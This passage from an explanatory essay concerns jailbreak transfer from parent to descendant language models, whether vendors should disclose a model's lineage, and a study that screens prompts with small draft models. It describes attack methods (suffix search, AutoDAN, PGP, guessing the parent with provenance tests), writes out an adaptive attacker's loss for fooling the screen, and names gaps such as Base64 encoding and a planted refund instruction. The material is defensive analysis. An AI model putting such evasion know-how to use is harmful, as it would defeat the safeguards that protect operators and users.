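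Copyright notices give some idea of how reliably developers would pass on warnings to one another. Permissive licences such as MIT allow almost any reuse if the copyright notice stays with the work. Jewitt and colleagues checked whether developers kept these notices in chains from dataset to model to application. Even where the dataset came with complete licence files, only 27.6% of the models trained on it kept its notice. Only 5.8% of applications kept the notice of a model they used.

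Developers have more reason to pass on a security warning than a copyright notice, so warnings might be passed on more often. But a warning about the assistant's ancestor would still reach the shop only if both the hobbyist who merged the ancestor and the vendor who fine-tuned the merge passed it on. A register that let the vendor subscribe directly to warnings about every ancestor would avoid this problem, but only if the vendor knew all the ancestors.

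The warning also has to be specific enough for developers to test their own models, but the same details would help attackers. The upstream company could send the attack prompts privately to the developers of known descendants and publish a general description later. Developers would need time to respond, because they would have to repeat their fine-tuning on the corrected parent's weights and test the result. Until then, they could add a filter or restrict the model's tools.

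### Whether to name the parent

The case for secrecy is that an attacker who knows the parent can practise on it unnoticed, as in the experiments by Tan and colleagues, and can prepare prompts for unreleased products. Without the parent's name, the attacker has to guess, and a wrong guess can make the attack fail. For example, suffixes built on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B almost never worked on descendants of Llama-2-13B.

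Secrecy gives less protection against a determined attacker, who can use provenance tests too. One such test, Stemma, needs 160 questions, and checking one possible parent took 38 seconds on the researchers' hardware. An attacker can also build prompts on several popular models and try them all. PGP, the strongest attack in that study, often succeeds even when the attacker guesses the wrong parent.

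A shop that isn't told which model its assistant descends from can't use that model's record to choose tests, or follow warnings about it. The shop may also buy a second assistant to check the first one's refunds, without realising that both descend from the same model and may be vulnerable to the same prompts.

The vendor can avoid most of this trade-off by naming the parent to customers and testers in confidence. Public disclosure also seems the better default for a widely used parent, since an attacker would probably guess it early anyway. But a vendor that knows of an unrepaired attack on the parent has good reason to delay disclosure until it has protected its own model. Vendors that distribute weights may have less choice, because even permissive licences require them to preserve upstream attribution.

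### Screening prompts with a small draft model

Defenders can also use transfer to detect attacks. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, May 2026) proposes having a very small model answer each prompt before the main model does. If a jailbreak built for the large model also works on the small one, the small model's answers will show what the prompt is really asking for.

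The small model writes 20 draft answers, which the user never sees. The system flags a draft if it is a refusal or if LlamaGuard 2, a classifier, labels the prompt and draft together as unsafe. If more than 15% of the drafts are flagged (at least four of the 20), the system refuses the request. Otherwise it passes the prompt to the main model.

The small model doesn't have to fall for every attack to be useful. In the researchers' tests, ordinary requests almost never led to unsafe drafts, so even a few unsafe drafts were informative.

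Cai and colleagues protected Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium, which have between 14 and 72 billion parameters. They used two kinds of automated jailbreak, the suffix search of Zou and colleagues and AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts. When OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, wrote the drafts, on average 32.4% fewer jailbreaks got through than when LlamaGuard 2 read only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for the suffix search but only 7.7% for AutoDAN, whose prompts seldom transferred to the small models.

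The researchers also compared the method with a filter that checks the main model's finished answer. The draft method let through 17.4% fewer jailbreaks on average, but results varied too much between models and attacks for this average to predict any one case well. The gain in speed was clearer, with the draft method rejecting attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. The other filter took up to 334 seconds because it could start only after the main model had finished.

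All three methods handled about 98% of harmless prompts correctly. A shop that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day would still block about 200 of them, the same number as with LlamaGuard 2 alone. The 98% figure may be optimistic, because in a further analysis in the same paper, accuracy reaches 95% at a threshold of 20%, which should block fewer harmless prompts than the 15% threshold used in the main test.

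The draft model does not need to be related to the main one. Cai and colleagues measured transfer to six small models, including a Llama and a Qwen, and chose OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, which come from neither family. These two may have been useful mainly because they have little safety training. A model that answers almost any harmful request will also answer many disguised ones, whether or not it shares a weakness with the main model. To tell whether the cause was a shared weakness or a lack of safety training, researchers would have to send the small models the same harmful requests without a jailbreak.

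Cai and colleagues discuss adaptive attackers but did not test the method against one. Such an attacker would look for a prompt that minimises

loss = −log p(main model gives the harmful answer) + λ × log p(draft model gives it),

where λ sets how much importance the attacker gives to keeping the draft model quiet. The researchers argue that this is difficult because the two models divide text into different tokens. That is an obstacle for a search that changes one token at a time. It matters much less to an attacker who has a language model rewrite whole prompts and keeps those that get past the screen, which is how Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested.

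A small model's drafts also can't reveal the meaning of a prompt that the model can't interpret. If it can't decode Base64, for example, its drafts may look harmless while the main model decodes the request and answers it. The method also doesn't address most prompt injection. A planted instruction to refund £400 contains nothing that LlamaGuard 2 would flag as harmful, and the draft model has no refund tool, so its drafts can't show what would happen.
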